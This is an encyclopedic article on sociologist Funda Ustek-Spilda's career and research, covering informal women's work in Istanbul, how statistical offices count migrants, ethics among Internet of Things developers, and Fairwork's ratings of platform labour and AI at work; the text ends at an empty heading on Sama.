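# Funda Ustek-Spilda: career and research on data, technology ethics and work

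## Education, career and early research on who gets counted

Funda Ustek-Spilda is a sociologist who studies data, the ethics of technology and working conditions. She is a senior lecturer in the Department of Digital Humanities at King's College London and leads its South East Asia programmes, according to the college's staff page, *Dr Funda Ustek Spilda*. She first researched informal work and official statistics, the figures on population, migration and work that national statistical offices and international bodies produce. She has since studied how developers of connected devices think about ethics, how digital platforms and AI companies treat workers, and how apps fill individual nursing shifts in the United States. She wrote most of this work with colleagues. Her name also appears as Funda Ustek and Funda Ustek Spilda.

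Ustek-Spilda took bachelor's degrees in political science and philosophy at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and went to Oxford in 2009 as the first holder of the Ertegun scholarship, according to *Dr Funda Ustek*, CEFTUS's speaker biography from a forum on Turkey. Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that rates platforms on how they treat workers, lists an MSc in Comparative Social Policy (2010) and a D.Phil., or doctorate, in Sociology (2015), both from Oxford. She has no degree in statistics, and her writing on the subject is based on ethnographic research in which she and her colleagues interviewed statisticians and watched them work.

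From 2014 to 2018 she was a postdoctoral researcher on the ARITHMUS project at Goldsmiths, University of London. She then became a research officer at the London School of Economics, where she worked on VIRT-EU, a European project on ethics among technology developers, according to LSE's *Dr Funda Ustek-Spilda*. She next managed Fairwork at the Oxford Internet Institute, and joined King's in 2024.

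Her current affiliation with Oxford is less clear. In September 2025, King's listed her as a research associate of both the Oxford Internet Institute and Fairwork, and in July 2026 the Roosevelt Institute's author biography, *Funda Ustek Spilda*, still described her as affiliated with the Oxford Internet Institute. But the Oxford Internet Institute itself listed her as a former research associate in May 2026. Its own listing is probably the most reliable, so most likely the association has ended and the other biographies are out of date.

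### The women whom the labour survey missed

Ustek-Spilda's doctoral thesis, *Invisibility, Struggle and Visibility* (2015), is about women in informal employment in Istanbul, meaning paid work that labour law, income tax and social insurance do not cover, either in law or in practice. She did the main fieldwork over eight months in 2012 in Kağıthane and Esenyurt, on the city's periphery, and built the study around 90 women. Most were migrants to Istanbul or the daughters of migrants. About half had only a primary school education, and 11 could not read or write. They sewed in small workshops, cleaned homes and offices, looked after children or did piecework at home. Full-time piecework for the textile industry paid 110 to 220 lira a month when the minimum wage was 701 lira. A domestic worker working five days a week could earn around 2,000 lira.

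She found the women through unions, municipal offices, village headmen and personal introductions, and then through one another. She does not present them as a representative sample. Her evidence from the employers' side is more limited. She interviewed eight employers and intermediaries, and only one of the more than 100 cleaning and childcare agencies she rang agreed to talk.

Researchers had long explained informal work either as a necessity for people who can find nothing else, or as a choice by people who want to avoid taxes and paperwork or try out a business idea. Ustek-Spilda noted that the evidence for choice came largely from self-employed men, and she thought neither explanation fitted the women she met. They knew their options were limited, but they still had ways to act. She placed these on a spectrum from invisibility through struggle to visibility.

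Invisibility means getting by without disturbing the arrangement at home or at work. *What is work?* (2015), an article from the same fieldwork, quotes a cleaner named Alev, who used to do bead embroidery in secret because her husband threatened to burn it. She slipped her earnings in with the grocery money he gave her. Struggle means testing the limits quietly. Single women who had been to the cinema said overtime had made them late, and wives made small changes to their routines and waited to see whether anyone objected. Visibility means open confrontation, such as demanding social insurance from an employer at the risk of losing the job, going on strike or breaking with a husband.

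Women moved back and forth along this line as their circumstances changed. Ustek-Spilda found that whether a woman could confront an employer depended on how much autonomy she had, whether she dealt with the employer directly and how easily someone else could take her place. A domestic worker whom a family trusted was in a fairly strong position, while a woman doing piecework at home for a middleman was in a weak one. Hiding also caused problems later, when a woman fell ill, had an accident, reached retirement without a pension or had to prove her experience to a formal employer.

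In 2008, Turkey's official rate of female labour force participation was 22 percent, among the lowest in the world. The usual explanation was that women who had worked on family farms became housewives when their families moved to the city. Ustek-Spilda argues that many of them were working but were not counted. The national Household Labour Force Survey directed its questions to heads of household, and women headed fewer than one household in ten. Drawing on earlier Turkish research, she adds that some men hid the women's jobs to pass as the sole breadwinner, and that interviewers often met the men in coffee houses, where they were even less likely to admit that a wife or daughter worked.

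*What is work?* adds that women's work can go uncounted even with a better choice of respondent, because the women themselves may not call it work. When Ustek-Spilda asked the women how they would describe themselves, 40 percent said "housewife" and another 25 percent said they were both housewives and working. Tayyibe, a mother of three, had piecework on her knees when she said that her husband works and that she is a housewife. Some women had a practical reason to call their work a pastime, since a husband who would have opposed a job might allow that. Others did not see their jobs as work because of what the jobs were like. Derin, who was 18, worked from eight in the morning to nine at night, sometimes later, in a shoe workshop without running water. When the staff heard that inspectors were coming, they drew the curtains and turned off the lights. Derin gave her wages to her parents and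 said she was just passing time.

The 40 percent figure does not measure how many workers the survey misses. As Ustek-Spilda points out, survey respondents answer a different question, whether they worked for an hour or more in a given week, and some of these women might have said yes. In her thesis, she cites a prediction that Turkey's female informal employment rate may be as high as 66 percent. Such a rate would normally be a share of employed women, but she reads it as almost seven in ten of all women. In the article, she again gives 66 percent as a share of all women, this time from a different source. Her explanation of why women are missed is convincing, but how many are missed remains an open question.

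She planned to turn the thesis into a book for Routledge, *Choosing to be Invisible, Dying to be Visible*, according to the author note to Scheel and Ustek-Spilda's 2018 blog post on migration data, *Big Data, Big Promises*.

### Counting as a way of making a population

At Goldsmiths she turned from studying people whom surveys miss to studying the statisticians who decide whom to look for. She worked on ARITHMUS ("Peopling Europe: How data make a people"), a project funded by the European Research Council. The sociologist Evelyn Ruppert led a team of four postdoctoral researchers, including Ustek-Spilda and Stephan Scheel, and one doctoral student. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the team followed statisticians at work in the national statistical offices of the United Kingdom, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey and Finland,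 as well as at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe.

The team's central claim was that statistical methods help to "enact" a population, bringing it into being as something a government can know and act on, rather than simply describing one that already exists. *Enacting migration through data practices* (Scheel, Ruppert and Ustek-Spilda, 2019), the introduction to a journal issue that grew out of a project workshop, explains this claim using migration. People cross borders for many reasons and for very different lengths of time. Nobody observes "migration" directly; offices arrive at it by defining, registering, counting, cleaning and estimating. The three researchers prefer "enact" to "construct", which suggests that somebody did it on purpose, and to "constitute", which suggests that it happened once. They argue that a category lasts only as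 long as people keep doing the work that sustains it.

The category "resident of Estonia" is concrete enough to test this abstract claim. UN guidelines define an international migrant as a person who moves to another country for at least a year, making it their new country of usual residence, but don't specify how a statistical office should establish this. In *The politics of expertise and ignorance in the field of migration management*, Scheel and Ustek-Spilda (2019) describe how Statistics Estonia, the national office, changed its position.

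Until 2016 the office relied mainly on moves that people had reported to the population register, but many who left never reported it. The office's software also required staff to enter an immigrant's previous country of residence before counting that person, which caused a large undercount of arrivals from other EU countries. Statisticians then devised a residency index. Every person in the register has an identification number, which lets the office link 14 government databases and look for "signs of life" during the year, such as a tax payment, a pension or a school enrolment. People with more signs get a higher score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The office counts anyone above 0.7 as a resident and anyone who stays below it for two years running as an emigrant.

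| Year | Main method | Immigrants | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Population register | 4,098 | 6,740 |
| 2014 | Population register | 3,904 | 4,637 |
| 2015 | Residency index | 15,413 | 13,003 |

Recorded immigration to Estonia nearly quadrupled in a year, and Statistics Estonia announced that immigration had exceeded emigration for the first time since the country regained independence. The agency attributed the jump to the new method, but someone who read only the headline would have thought that Estonia had changed from a country people leave to one they move to.

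In one sense, then, the index does make residents, because the statistical office chose the 0.7 threshold and a different one would give Estonia a different population. Such choices matter because official categories affect social policy and the distribution of money, as CORDIS notes.

Scheel and Ustek-Spilda go further, arguing that there is no objective migration reality against which to measure a count. Statisticians who speak of "under-coverage", meaning people whom a count misses, believe they are comparing the count with reality, but on this view they are only ever comparing it with another count. The Estonian case does not support so strong a claim. The EU citizens whom the old software left out were living in Estonia before the index picked them up, and calling the software faulty makes sense only if they were. Statisticians did need other data to notice the problem, but how they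 learn about residents is a separate question from whether the residents were there.

### Statisticians as policy-makers

In *Statisticians as back-office policy-makers* (2020), which she wrote alone, Ustek-Spilda asks who makes these choices and with what authority. She starts from the theory of street-level bureaucracy, according to which legislatures and ministers make only part of policy. Officials who deal with the public have some discretion when they grant a benefit or impose a sanction, and their many small decisions add up to what people experience as the government.

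Ustek-Spilda extends the theory to officials who may never meet a citizen, drawing on ethnographic fieldwork at national statistical institutes and international statistical meetings across Europe. She argues that statistical guidelines and definitions are abstract, so statisticians have to make a series of methodological decisions before they can apply them, and that in doing so they make policy as well as implement it. She also objects to treating discretion as purely human, because what a statistician can decide depends on what the technology allows and on what other officials, in the same institution and elsewhere, have already decided.

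*Big Data, Big Promises*, by Scheel and Ustek-Spilda, shows how such decisions affect asylum seekers by comparing two national statistical offices. Germany's office counts asylum seekers in both its migration statistics and its population, whether their claims are pending, accepted or rejected. Its count includes 154,780 people whose presence the state "tolerates" because it cannot deport them. Norway's office leaves all asylum seekers out of the population because it relies on the national population register, which requires a personal number that they receive only once their application is granted. In *Software-Sorted Exclusion of Asylum Seekers in Norway and Finland*, Ustek-Spilda and Alastalo (2020) examined this kind of exclusion through fieldwork in the two Nordic countries and at Eurostat and the UN commission. They describe identification numbers as the backbone of many European welfare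 states, so being left out of the register can have consequences beyond the statistics.

The Norwegian case illustrates very well how technology and other people's decisions constrain a statistician, but it gives less support to the other half of Ustek-Spilda's argument, that statisticians are policy-makers. The decisive rule, that asylum seekers get no number until they are granted asylum, concerns registration, so a statistician who inherits the register also inherits the exclusion. The statistical office could perhaps have added asylum seekers from another source, and to that extent leaving them out is its own choice. But "policy-maker" is a strong word for someone in that position. It suits the German office better, or the Estonians who set the threshold at 0.7.

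### Strategic ignorance and the world migration map

Statisticians know a good deal about the weaknesses of their figures. The 2011 census found 464,000 more people in England and Wales than published estimates had suggested, largely because the border survey had missed immigrants from Eastern Europe. In Latvia, the census of the same year found 155,000 fewer people than estimated, because people had left without telling the authorities. Yet migration figures are often presented to the public as exact numbers. Scheel and Ustek-Spilda wanted to know what happens to statisticians' doubts before the figures reach the public.

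Scheel and Ustek-Spilda borrow the idea of strategic ignorance from the sociologist Linsey McGoey. It means keeping known gaps or limits in knowledge out of view because doing so is useful to someone, though this need not be planned or even conscious. They apply the idea to an interactive world map that the International Organization for Migration (IOM) put online in 2016. The IOM runs migration programmes largely with government money. Scheel and Ustek-Spilda traced the map's figures back to the offices that had produced them and found four practices of strategic ignorance.

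Omission means leaving out a known problem. Every emigrant from one country should be an immigrant in another, but the records rarely agree. For 2015, the United Kingdom reported 42,403 immigrants from Poland, while Poland reported 11,682 emigrants to the United Kingdom. Such mismatches do not appear on the IOM's map, which shows 66,046 Latvians in the United Kingdom whichever country the user starts from. The IOM had taken UN estimates of immigrants living in each country and reused them as counts of emigrants from the countries of origin. There is a case for this, since statisticians usually trust arrival data more than departure data, but nothing on the map indicated that the IOM had done it.

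Compression combines results from different methods into one picture. The UN dataset behind the map draws on censuses, surveys and government registers, which define migrants differently, but the map presents all their figures as the same kind of number. For example, it shows 202,348 immigrants in Estonia, including one from Sudan.

Deflection means putting the awkward details somewhere else. A line below the map named the UN department that had published the data, but users who wanted to know how the data were produced had to follow a link to the documentation. Even that was little help, because it gave the same stock paragraph for Estonia and Latvia, whose offices work quite differently.

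Sanitizing takes place earlier, inside the statistical offices, when they write metadata, the notes that explain how a dataset came about. None of the metadata on Estonia's migration figures mentions the software problem. Unregistered emigration appears only from 2016, when it helped to justify the new index. Statisticians told the researchers that they were short of time and had to stop somewhere. One asked: "who will read 5000 steps in SPSS?" (SPSS is a statistics program.)

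The four practices are well documented, but there is less evidence that they are strategic. The interviews cited are with statisticians, several of whom blamed deadlines for poor metadata. Scheel and Ustek-Spilda base their argument about the IOM on the map and on what the organisation stands to gain, which is a reputation for expertise and support for the belief that governments can manage migration. Their argument is plausible, but a designer who wanted a simple map might have produced the same one. Because strategic ignorance may be unconscious, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The IOM also runs a data centre whose experts sometimes publicly discuss the limits of migration figures. The two researchers answer that these experts question the current methods but never the idea that migration can be measured.

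### The book *Data Practices*

Ruppert and Scheel's *Data Practices* (Goldsmiths Press, 2021) brought together the project's main results. Ustek-Spilda wrote its third chapter, on how offices define "usual residents", with Francisca Grommé and Ruppert. In *Book Review* (2022), for the LSE Review of Books, Leonard recommended the book for introductory courses in statistics and data science. She found it less theoretical than earlier work on the politics of statistics and easier for statisticians to use. Her one reservation was that it touches only briefly on the history of racism and other discrimination in state counting, but she did not think this a major weakness because other authors have covered it.

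Leonard also highlights what the book calls the "double edge of enumeration". People need to be counted for a government to recognise and support them, but being counted also makes them easier to evict, detain or deport. The women in Istanbul had faced a similar trade-off within their families. Unrecorded work brought no pension, but for some of them it was the only work a husband or father would allow.

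## How developers of connected devices deal with ethics

Ustek-Spilda's next project was also about people who produce data, but in start-ups rather than statistical offices. VIRT-EU (Values and Ethics in Innovation for Responsible Technology in Europe) studied developers of the Internet of Things, everyday objects such as doorbells and thermostats that carry sensors and exchange data over a network. It ran for 36 months from January 2017, funded by Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. Irina Shklovski of the IT University of Copenhagen coordinated the six partners: her own university, LSE, Uppsala University, the Politecnico di Torino, the Copenhagen Institute of Interaction Design and the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation.

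At LSE, Ustek-Spilda worked with Alison Powell, the principal investigator, and Sebastián Lehuedé, the research assistant, according to LSE's *Virt-EU* page. The LSE team did much of the project's ethnographic fieldwork. Ustek-Spilda interviewed developers and talked to them at events, was first author of the team's main article, ran workshops and co-edited the final report.

The project studied how developers make ethical decisions while designing a product. According to CORDIS's *VIRT-EU* summary, it started from the assumption that designers "enact" ethics when they debate which tools to use or how to handle data. The ARITHMUS team had used the same word about statisticians and populations. Here it means that a company's ethics lies in what its people do each day, which may differ from the values on its website.

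### A theory for people with little room to act

When developers talked about ethical decisions, they often turned to efficiency, optimisation and costs. The trolley problem also came up. In this thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the 2019 conference paper *Peril v. Promise*, Ustek-Spilda, Powell, Shklovski and Lehuedé object that such puzzles reduce a decision to two options. They add that nobody can calculate all the consequences of a new technology, so people who try leave a great deal out.

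The project began with virtue ethics, which concerns what a good person would do and how people acquire good habits. In *Final Report*, Shklovski, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues (2019) explain that virtue ethics tends to make the individual responsible, but a developer in a small company may know what is right and lack the means to do it. They therefore added the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which focuses on what people can actually do in their circumstances. This approach also applies to users, because a developer's choices widen or narrow what users can do. The third part, care ethics, starts from people's obligations to one another and includes those whom such discussions usually leave out.

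The LSE team defined ethics as "values in action with responsibilities for power", a phrase explained in *Public communication of in-depth research* (Powell, Ustek-Spilda and Lehuedé, 2018). "Values in action" means that a researcher should look at what developers do about privacy, for example, as well as what they say about it. Values often compete, and people designing a product have to put one before another. "Responsibilities for power" refers to developers' power to decide what data a device collects and where the data go, while users can see less and less of how it works. Investors and others also have power over developers, and the team wanted the definition to cover both kinds of power.

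Ustek-Spilda asked many developers whether they could have made their product differently. One of them worked at a company that makes a camera for fridges. The camera takes a picture each time someone opens the door and sends it to the owner's phone, so that the owner can plan meals and waste less food.

The company clearly wanted to reduce food waste and the mental work of keeping track of what is in the fridge. But its product puts another camera in the home, and a picture does not show whether the milk has gone off. Sensors that detect spoiled food would do more to reduce waste, but they would be far more complex because people keep so many different things in a fridge, and customers might have to buy a new fridge. Ustek-Spilda suggests that these drawbacks, along with investors' preference for simple products that can grow quickly, may have led the company to choose the camera.

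After choosing a camera, a company still has to decide how to connect it. In the research poster *Ethical Things*, Powell, Ustek-Spilda and Lehuedé point out that Bluetooth can be more private and secure but has problems with stability. Wi-Fi lets several devices access the camera at once, but a badly made camera could then expose the home network. Either way, the device will probably be hard to recycle.

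The example shows very well how an ethical decision can look purely technical. It explains less well why this company built a camera, because Ustek-Spilda reports what the developer hoped to achieve but not how the developer answered her question, and the constraints are her own conjecture.

### Disengaged, Pragmatist and Idealist

*Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things* (Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin, 2019) gives the fullest account of the fieldwork. Over two years, the researchers made more than 100 visits to meetups, product showcases, workshops and conferences in London, Barcelona, Geneva, Copenhagen and Belgrade. They also interviewed developers and followed an accelerator, a programme that trains start-ups and helps them find investors. They concentrated on small companies, which have little money or legal advice and expect most start-ups to fail within two years.

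The article's main concept, "social milieu", comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre and means the spaces where people form a shared understanding of how they ought to act. For these developers, those spaces included meetups and accelerators. The researchers distinguish three "action positions" within this milieu: Disengaged, Pragmatist and Idealist. These describe what developers feel able to do in their situation, so the same person could in principle move from one to another.

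Disengaged developers complied with the law and postponed other ethical questions. A co-founder of a company that puts sensors in sportswear said she would be interested in ethics, "but investors do not care about ethics, they care about actual products". Her company was trying to raise enough money to keep operating until the next investment round. In her blog post *Do-ers v. Postpon-ers*, Ustek-Spilda quotes a founder who said ethics never made it onto her to-do list.

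The team also went through ten years of records from London's Internet of Things meetup group. Ethics had been a topic at only one of nearly 90 meetings, and Shklovski and colleagues add that the speaker at that meeting was from VIRT-EU. The project's Twitter analysis, which started from 103 European accounts, similarly found that accounts that discussed ethics were no more likely to follow one another, even though the researchers counted hashtags about security and open source as ethics.

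The meetup count probably understates developers' interest in ethics, because a meeting on sensor networks could involve a good deal of ethics without the word appearing in the programme. In a blog post that Powell and colleagues include, Lehuedé, who gave that one talk, argues that developers face many moral questions that they don't call ethical, such as which network a device should use. He also valued the meetup because engineers there had to explain themselves to designers, lawyers and academics.

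Pragmatists took up ethics where it served the business. Several companies anonymised all their data to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that came into force in May 2018, and one developer said this spared them from having to "do ethics". "John", a pseudonym, ran a company that supplied solar-powered batteries to poor rural communities to keep their phones working. Its website promised "Power for All" and cited the UN's development goals. John told the researchers that he was "a capitalist", that he was in it for the money, and that he had picked India for the size of its rural population.

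Virtue ethics gives weight to John's motive, while a consequentialist would mainly want to know whether the villagers are better off with the batteries. The researchers did not examine this.

Idealists wanted to change the industry, or at least to prevent certain uses of their own products. Hadeel had developed a wearable device for people with speech difficulties. She did not want the entertainment industry to use it, though she might have made money that way, because she had founded the company to help vulnerable people and their families. The owner of a design studio in Amsterdam kept facial recognition out of his products although clients thought it was cool. Marcus, who had worked in technology and design for over twenty years, wanted to decentralise networks to give people more control over their data. Others kept steady jobs at conventional companies and pursued their ideals at meetups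 and in online forums.

Ustek-Spilda and colleagues argue that developers often have good intentions but that their milieu limits how far they can act on them. The three positions alone do not establish this, partly because the article does not say how many developers took each one. John and Hadeel also behaved very differently, though both were interviewed in London. Differences in character might explain that contrast just as well as the milieu.

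The IoT Mark provides better evidence because the researchers could watch one group change over two years. It was a volunteer project to create a label for connected devices that met ethical standards, for example on personal data and sustainable materials. At its five workshops, software developers, mostly white men, outnumbered the other participants and were the loudest. They wanted principles that companies could easily adopt, and checklists instead of questions that required thought. In the end, the group replaced its whole privacy section with principles from the GDPR.

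Shklovski and colleagues report that a certification scheme would have been too expensive and taken too much of the volunteers' time, so the mark became a free online self-assessment, which in their view mostly measures legal liability. One developer had argued at a meeting that ethical principles are pointless if nobody can follow them. The argument is reasonable, as were the compromises through which the group seems to have lost most of its ambition.

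### Leaving it to someone else

*Peril v. Promise* describes what developers expected to happen. Some thought problems with the technology would be resolved as it matured. Others wanted more regulation, because companies would not restrain themselves if that meant losing ground to competitors. A third group placed their hopes in conscious developers and consumers, but many of them soon came to rely on consumers alone, since a subcontractor or a new start-up can do little to change the industry. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues argue that all three views postpone the decision and shift responsibility to others.

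This is a fair criticism of the first view but less so of the second. It may be true that no company can afford to act alone, in which case regulation is a solution rather than an excuse. The project's fieldwork supports this, since the GDPR had a clearer effect on what companies did than anything else the researchers describe. But the GDPR also narrowed the conversation, and developers had much more to say about how to anonymise data than about why anyone should.

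### The tools and how developers received them

VIRT-EU also set out to help developers. The researchers reviewed more than 70 existing ethics tools and found that few dealt with conflicts between values or supported a team throughout development. They then made several of their own.

The Politecnico di Torino wrote a questionnaire called the Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (PESIA). Its first part covers data protection and resembles assessments that companies already carry out. The second part uses short cases to raise ethical and social issues. The Turin lawyers chose the values behind the questions by studying decisions by European courts and data protection authorities. PESIA has no pass mark because there is no settled way to measure ethical risk.

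The Copenhagen design institute built the Ethical Stack, a website on which a team lists the parts of its product, from materials to outside companies, and connects them to the values it wants the product to have. The software then asks questions and looks for contradictions the team can discuss, such as saying it cares about dignity but also that its device will monitor people in bathrooms. The team then does exercises on paper. In one, it imagines that everyone in the world owns its product and works out what would go well, badly or strangely. This is reasoning from consequences, which the project had played down in its theory, but it seems hard to make a design tool without it.

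The institute also worked with other partners on a role-play called Bear & Co. Players join a fictional company whose teddy bear delivers voice messages from parents to their children. They state their values, work through dilemmas and receive a printed receipt showing how well they kept to those values. More than 100 people visited it at each of two events, in Linz in 2018 and Glasgow in 2019.

Ustek-Spilda led or co-led workshops in London, Belgrade, Edinburgh and Rotterdam, and presented the Ethical Stack to the London meetup group in December 2019. She also made "ethical unboxing" videos, modelled on YouTube videos in which people unpack new products. In one, she and Ed Johnson-Williams of the Open Rights Group reviewed Sammy Screamer, an alarm that goes off when someone moves a bag or a pram. They liked its cautious design but wanted to know more about what the company did with the data.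 In another, she and Powell looked at four smartwatches for children and found that only one came with information on how it gathered or stored data.

Developers and other testers had mixed reactions to the tools. They found PESIA too technical, too abstract and too long, and the Open Rights Group simplified it. The online version was still behind a password when the project ended because the Turin team worried about liability. Six finalists in a design competition tried an early online tool that helped teams agree on their values. They found it interesting but slow, could imagine using it once, and had trouble applying the values in practice. Workshops went better because a facilitator could adapt the difficult questions to the participants.

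### Ethics tools under commercial pressure

There is no evidence on whether any of this changed a product. The project planned to measure the tools' effect on developers, but after the mid-term review it spent the resources on other things. This was the only milestone it missed. As evidence of impact, Shklovski and colleagues cite more than 600 downloads a month of a software library for analysing networks, but this has no bearing on how developers deal with ethics. They acknowledge that the tools were prototypes. Halfway through the project, they had put research before publicity, partly to avoid adding to a "graveyard of ethics tools".

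Finished tools might not have been enough either. The founders who neglected ethics said that they had no time and that their investors did not care. The paper exercises take between 20 minutes and an hour, which partly answers the first complaint, but they do nothing about the second. A team that discovers a conflict between its product and its values still has to tell an investor that fixing it will cost money. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues accept that raising ethics as a concern may not enable people to act on their values, and suggest looking for other ways to sustain businesses. Ustek-Spilda later raised a similar doubt when criticising voluntary AI ethics principles.

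The tools can at least help people talk about ethics. Many workshop participants wanted to do so but lacked the vocabulary, and an exercise gives a designer a legitimate occasion to raise a worry. It will probably help most early on, before the team has committed to a camera or a network, when the better option is still easy to choose. It is unlikely to have done much for the sportswear company, which was trying to survive until its next investment round.

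In *Addressing Ethical Gaps in “Technology for Good”*, Powell, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues (2022) returned to the problem by studying start-ups that aim to do good. They found that outcomes often failed to match intentions, even where people made ethics a priority. They recommend considering care and capability across the whole setting in which people innovate, instead of leaving them to individuals. They also reintroduce consequences as an ethical consideration alongside virtue.

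## Fairwork and the criticism of AI ethics at work

Many developers in the VIRT-EU project had good intentions but little money, time or authority to act on them. At the Oxford Internet Institute, Ustek-Spilda joined Fairwork, a project that puts pressure on companies from outside. It rates digital labour platforms, companies whose apps or websites match workers with paid tasks or shifts and often set the terms. Fairwork publishes the scores and tries to negotiate improvements. In an interview for Arets's *Researchers in action*, an article about a podcast on gig work, Ustek-Spilda called this "action research", meaning that the researchers try to improve the conditions they study.

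As project manager, she coordinated Fairwork's network and its sub-projects and handled relations with funders and partner institutions, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Walking the walk*. She also worked on several of the research projects. Fairwork began in India and South Africa and had reached 38 countries by the time of the interview. It works in each country with local researchers who know the laws and customs. Ustek-Spilda told Arets that Fairwork updates its criteria every year, after long discussions with all the national teams. One recent change concerned targets that might push workers to take risks such as speeding.

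### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork has five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, for a maximum of ten, and a company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. For pay, the first point requires the local minimum wage and the second a living wage, which should give workers and their dependants a decent standard of living. For representation, the first point requires a company to let workers organise and speak up without risk. The second requires steps towards bargaining with a recognised union or similar body, or a real say for workers in running the company.

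The researchers start with public information and company documents, then interview managers and workers. The workers are not a representative sample, but they can explain how managers organise the work and whether the company follows its own policies. In the AI assessments, outside reviewers also score the evidence before everyone agrees on a provisional result. The company sees this result before publication and can submit more evidence or change its policies to earn more points. Much of the negotiation takes place at this stage.

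By 2026, 88 companies had agreed to 443 changes, according to Fairwork's *Impact* page, up from 156 changes at 44 platforms when Arets interviewed Ustek-Spilda. Of these changes, 140 concern management, 101 conditions, 100 contracts, 65 pay and only 37 representation. The translation platform Creative Words made 14 changes in 2023 and became the first platform to score ten out of ten. The total is hard to interpret because a translated contract and a living wage each count as one change. It also includes agreed changes that companies did not always carry out.

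Arets liked the project but found it strange that a company gets a point only when Fairwork has verifiable evidence. As a result, the scores do not always give a complete picture. Arets also explains that the rule rewards platforms for cooperating, which opens a conversation about improvements. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek-Spilda et al., 2023) acknowledges that a missing point means only that the researchers could not confirm that a company complies with the principle, and does not prove that the company violates it.

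The rule makes sense as a way to get companies to talk. It works less well for consumers, whom Fairwork also wants to steer towards better-scoring companies. A zero may mean either that working conditions are terrible or that nobody at the company answered the researchers' questions.

### Four objections to AI ethics guidelines

Fairwork's researchers also took an interest in AI, which many platforms use to manage workers. *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022) criticised the ethical guidelines that governments and technology companies were publishing. Matthew Cole led the writing, with Callum Cant, Ustek-Spilda and Fairwork's director, Mark Graham. Ustek-Spilda contributed mainly on the ethics questions.

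They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "AI ethics" and got 2,922 results. Adding "work" reduced this to 1,321, of which 309 were in the social sciences. Only 58 of those discussed work and employment. This is a rough measure, since it leaves out papers in other fields and includes some on topics like predictive policing, which has little to do with working conditions. But the guidelines had a similar gap. A US presidential order on AI in government did not discuss work, and the European Parliament's guidelines mentioned workers as one of nine groups with a stake in AI.

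The paper's first objection, "Not everything is a trolley problem", continues an argument from VIRT-EU. Cole and colleagues argue that guidelines mix ethical theories to suit whoever is writing them, and that puzzles with two options leave no room to ask whether anyone should build the system. Their example is a recruiting tool that Amazon trained on ten years of its own hiring decisions and later scrapped. The tool reproduced the bias against women in those decisions. The four researchers want people to ask whether a company should automate hiring decisions before they ask how to design better hiring software, which is the focus of much of the discussion of such cases.

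They also argue that AI "is not that special". People who expect it to transform everything soon may neglect the workers it already affects, or put off regulation because the technology moves too fast. Treating AI as exceptional can also lower research standards. One group trained a neural network on Los Angeles police data to identify gang crimes, without the ethical review that a comparable social science study would have needed. The data drew on a gang database that police officers had falsified.

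The argument about neglect is convincing, but its technical claims are out of date. In 2022, Cole and colleagues wrote that the most advanced systems, such as GPT-3, had almost no general ability, but leading models can now do a wide range of work. A company that monitors its staff with AI still resembles earlier employers in many ways, so the history of workplace technology remains useful. The advice to save "finite ethical energy" for present problems is riskier, because a problem that looked speculative in 2022 may need an answer a few years later.

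The paper mentions existential risk only when quoting a list by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of issues competing for regulators' attention: explainable algorithms, privacy, security against attacks, bias and the possible "existential risk" from superintelligent AI. Cole and colleagues object that the list omits work. Ustek-Spilda does not seem to have published a direct statement of her own on AI safety or existential risk.

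Their third objection is that broad principles hide conflicts of interest. An employer and a union can both sign a document that calls for "fair" AI while disagreeing about what is fair. IBM's guidelines discuss a virtual assistant for hotel rooms and treat fairness as avoiding algorithmic bias. They do not address low wages in hotels or whether the assistant will make staff less skilled or put them out of work. If a company can also dismiss people through software without explaining the decision, its managers can avoid responsibility by blaming the system. Uber's facial recognition, for example, failed to recognise many non-white drivers, who then lost access to their accounts.

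The last objection is that technology companies write and enforce their own rules. Google set up an outside advisory council on AI ethics in 2019 and disbanded it about a week later. Google, IBM and Microsoft have developed tools to reduce bias in AI, but Cole and colleagues point out that none of these tools addresses companies' preference for shareholders' interests over workers' interests. They conclude that only outsiders can hold companies to account.

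### Standards that outsiders check

The paper also proposes standards of its own, drafted for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that funded the work. The text promises ten, but the table lists nine:

- guarantee decent work
- build fair supply chains
- explain how AI affects people's jobs
- reduce bias and inequality
- make fair decisions that workers can appeal
- collect and use data fairly
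- improve health and safety
- redesign jobs instead of destroying them
- support collective bargaining

Cant and colleagues report that the team consulted governments, companies, unions and experts through 21 interviews, a focus group and a survey sent to 117 more people. In 2023, GPAI and Fairwork turned the results into a scoring system that uses Fairwork's usual five principles.

Cole and colleagues' two main complaints about voluntary guidelines were that companies interpret the rules themselves and face few consequences for breaking them. The new standards address the first complaint well, because people outside the company write the rules and judge whether it follows them. The standards do less about the second. A company can refuse to take part, reject the advice or stop cooperating, and Fairwork can do little more than publish a bad score.

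The paper illustrates both points with the delivery platform Glovo. After low scores in Ecuador and Ghana, Glovo consulted Fairwork and introduced a living wage guarantee for the hours couriers were logged in, among other changes, but it did not accept all of Fairwork's suggestions.

Collective bargaining gives workers more power than a rating does. German workers at the clothing retailer H&M used their works council, an elected body with legal rights, to delay new tracking technology and software to help manage their work. For workplaces without a union, the draft standards provide for anonymous consultation, which gives workers some say but no comparable right to stop the employer.

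The standards avoid self-regulation but are still voluntary, and Cole and colleagues largely accept this. They write that laws offer the best accountability and hope their work will influence legislation. There is some sign of this, as Fairwork reports that in 2023 the US senator Ed Markey and other members of Congress drew on the AI principles in a letter to technology companies about data workers. In July 2024, Ustek-Spilda and five colleagues published *Platform Workers Still Require Regulatory Protection*, which Fairwork lists among its publications. In 2025, Fairwork's researchers repeated that voluntary measures alone are not enough, according to HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds*.

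### What the researchers found at Sama

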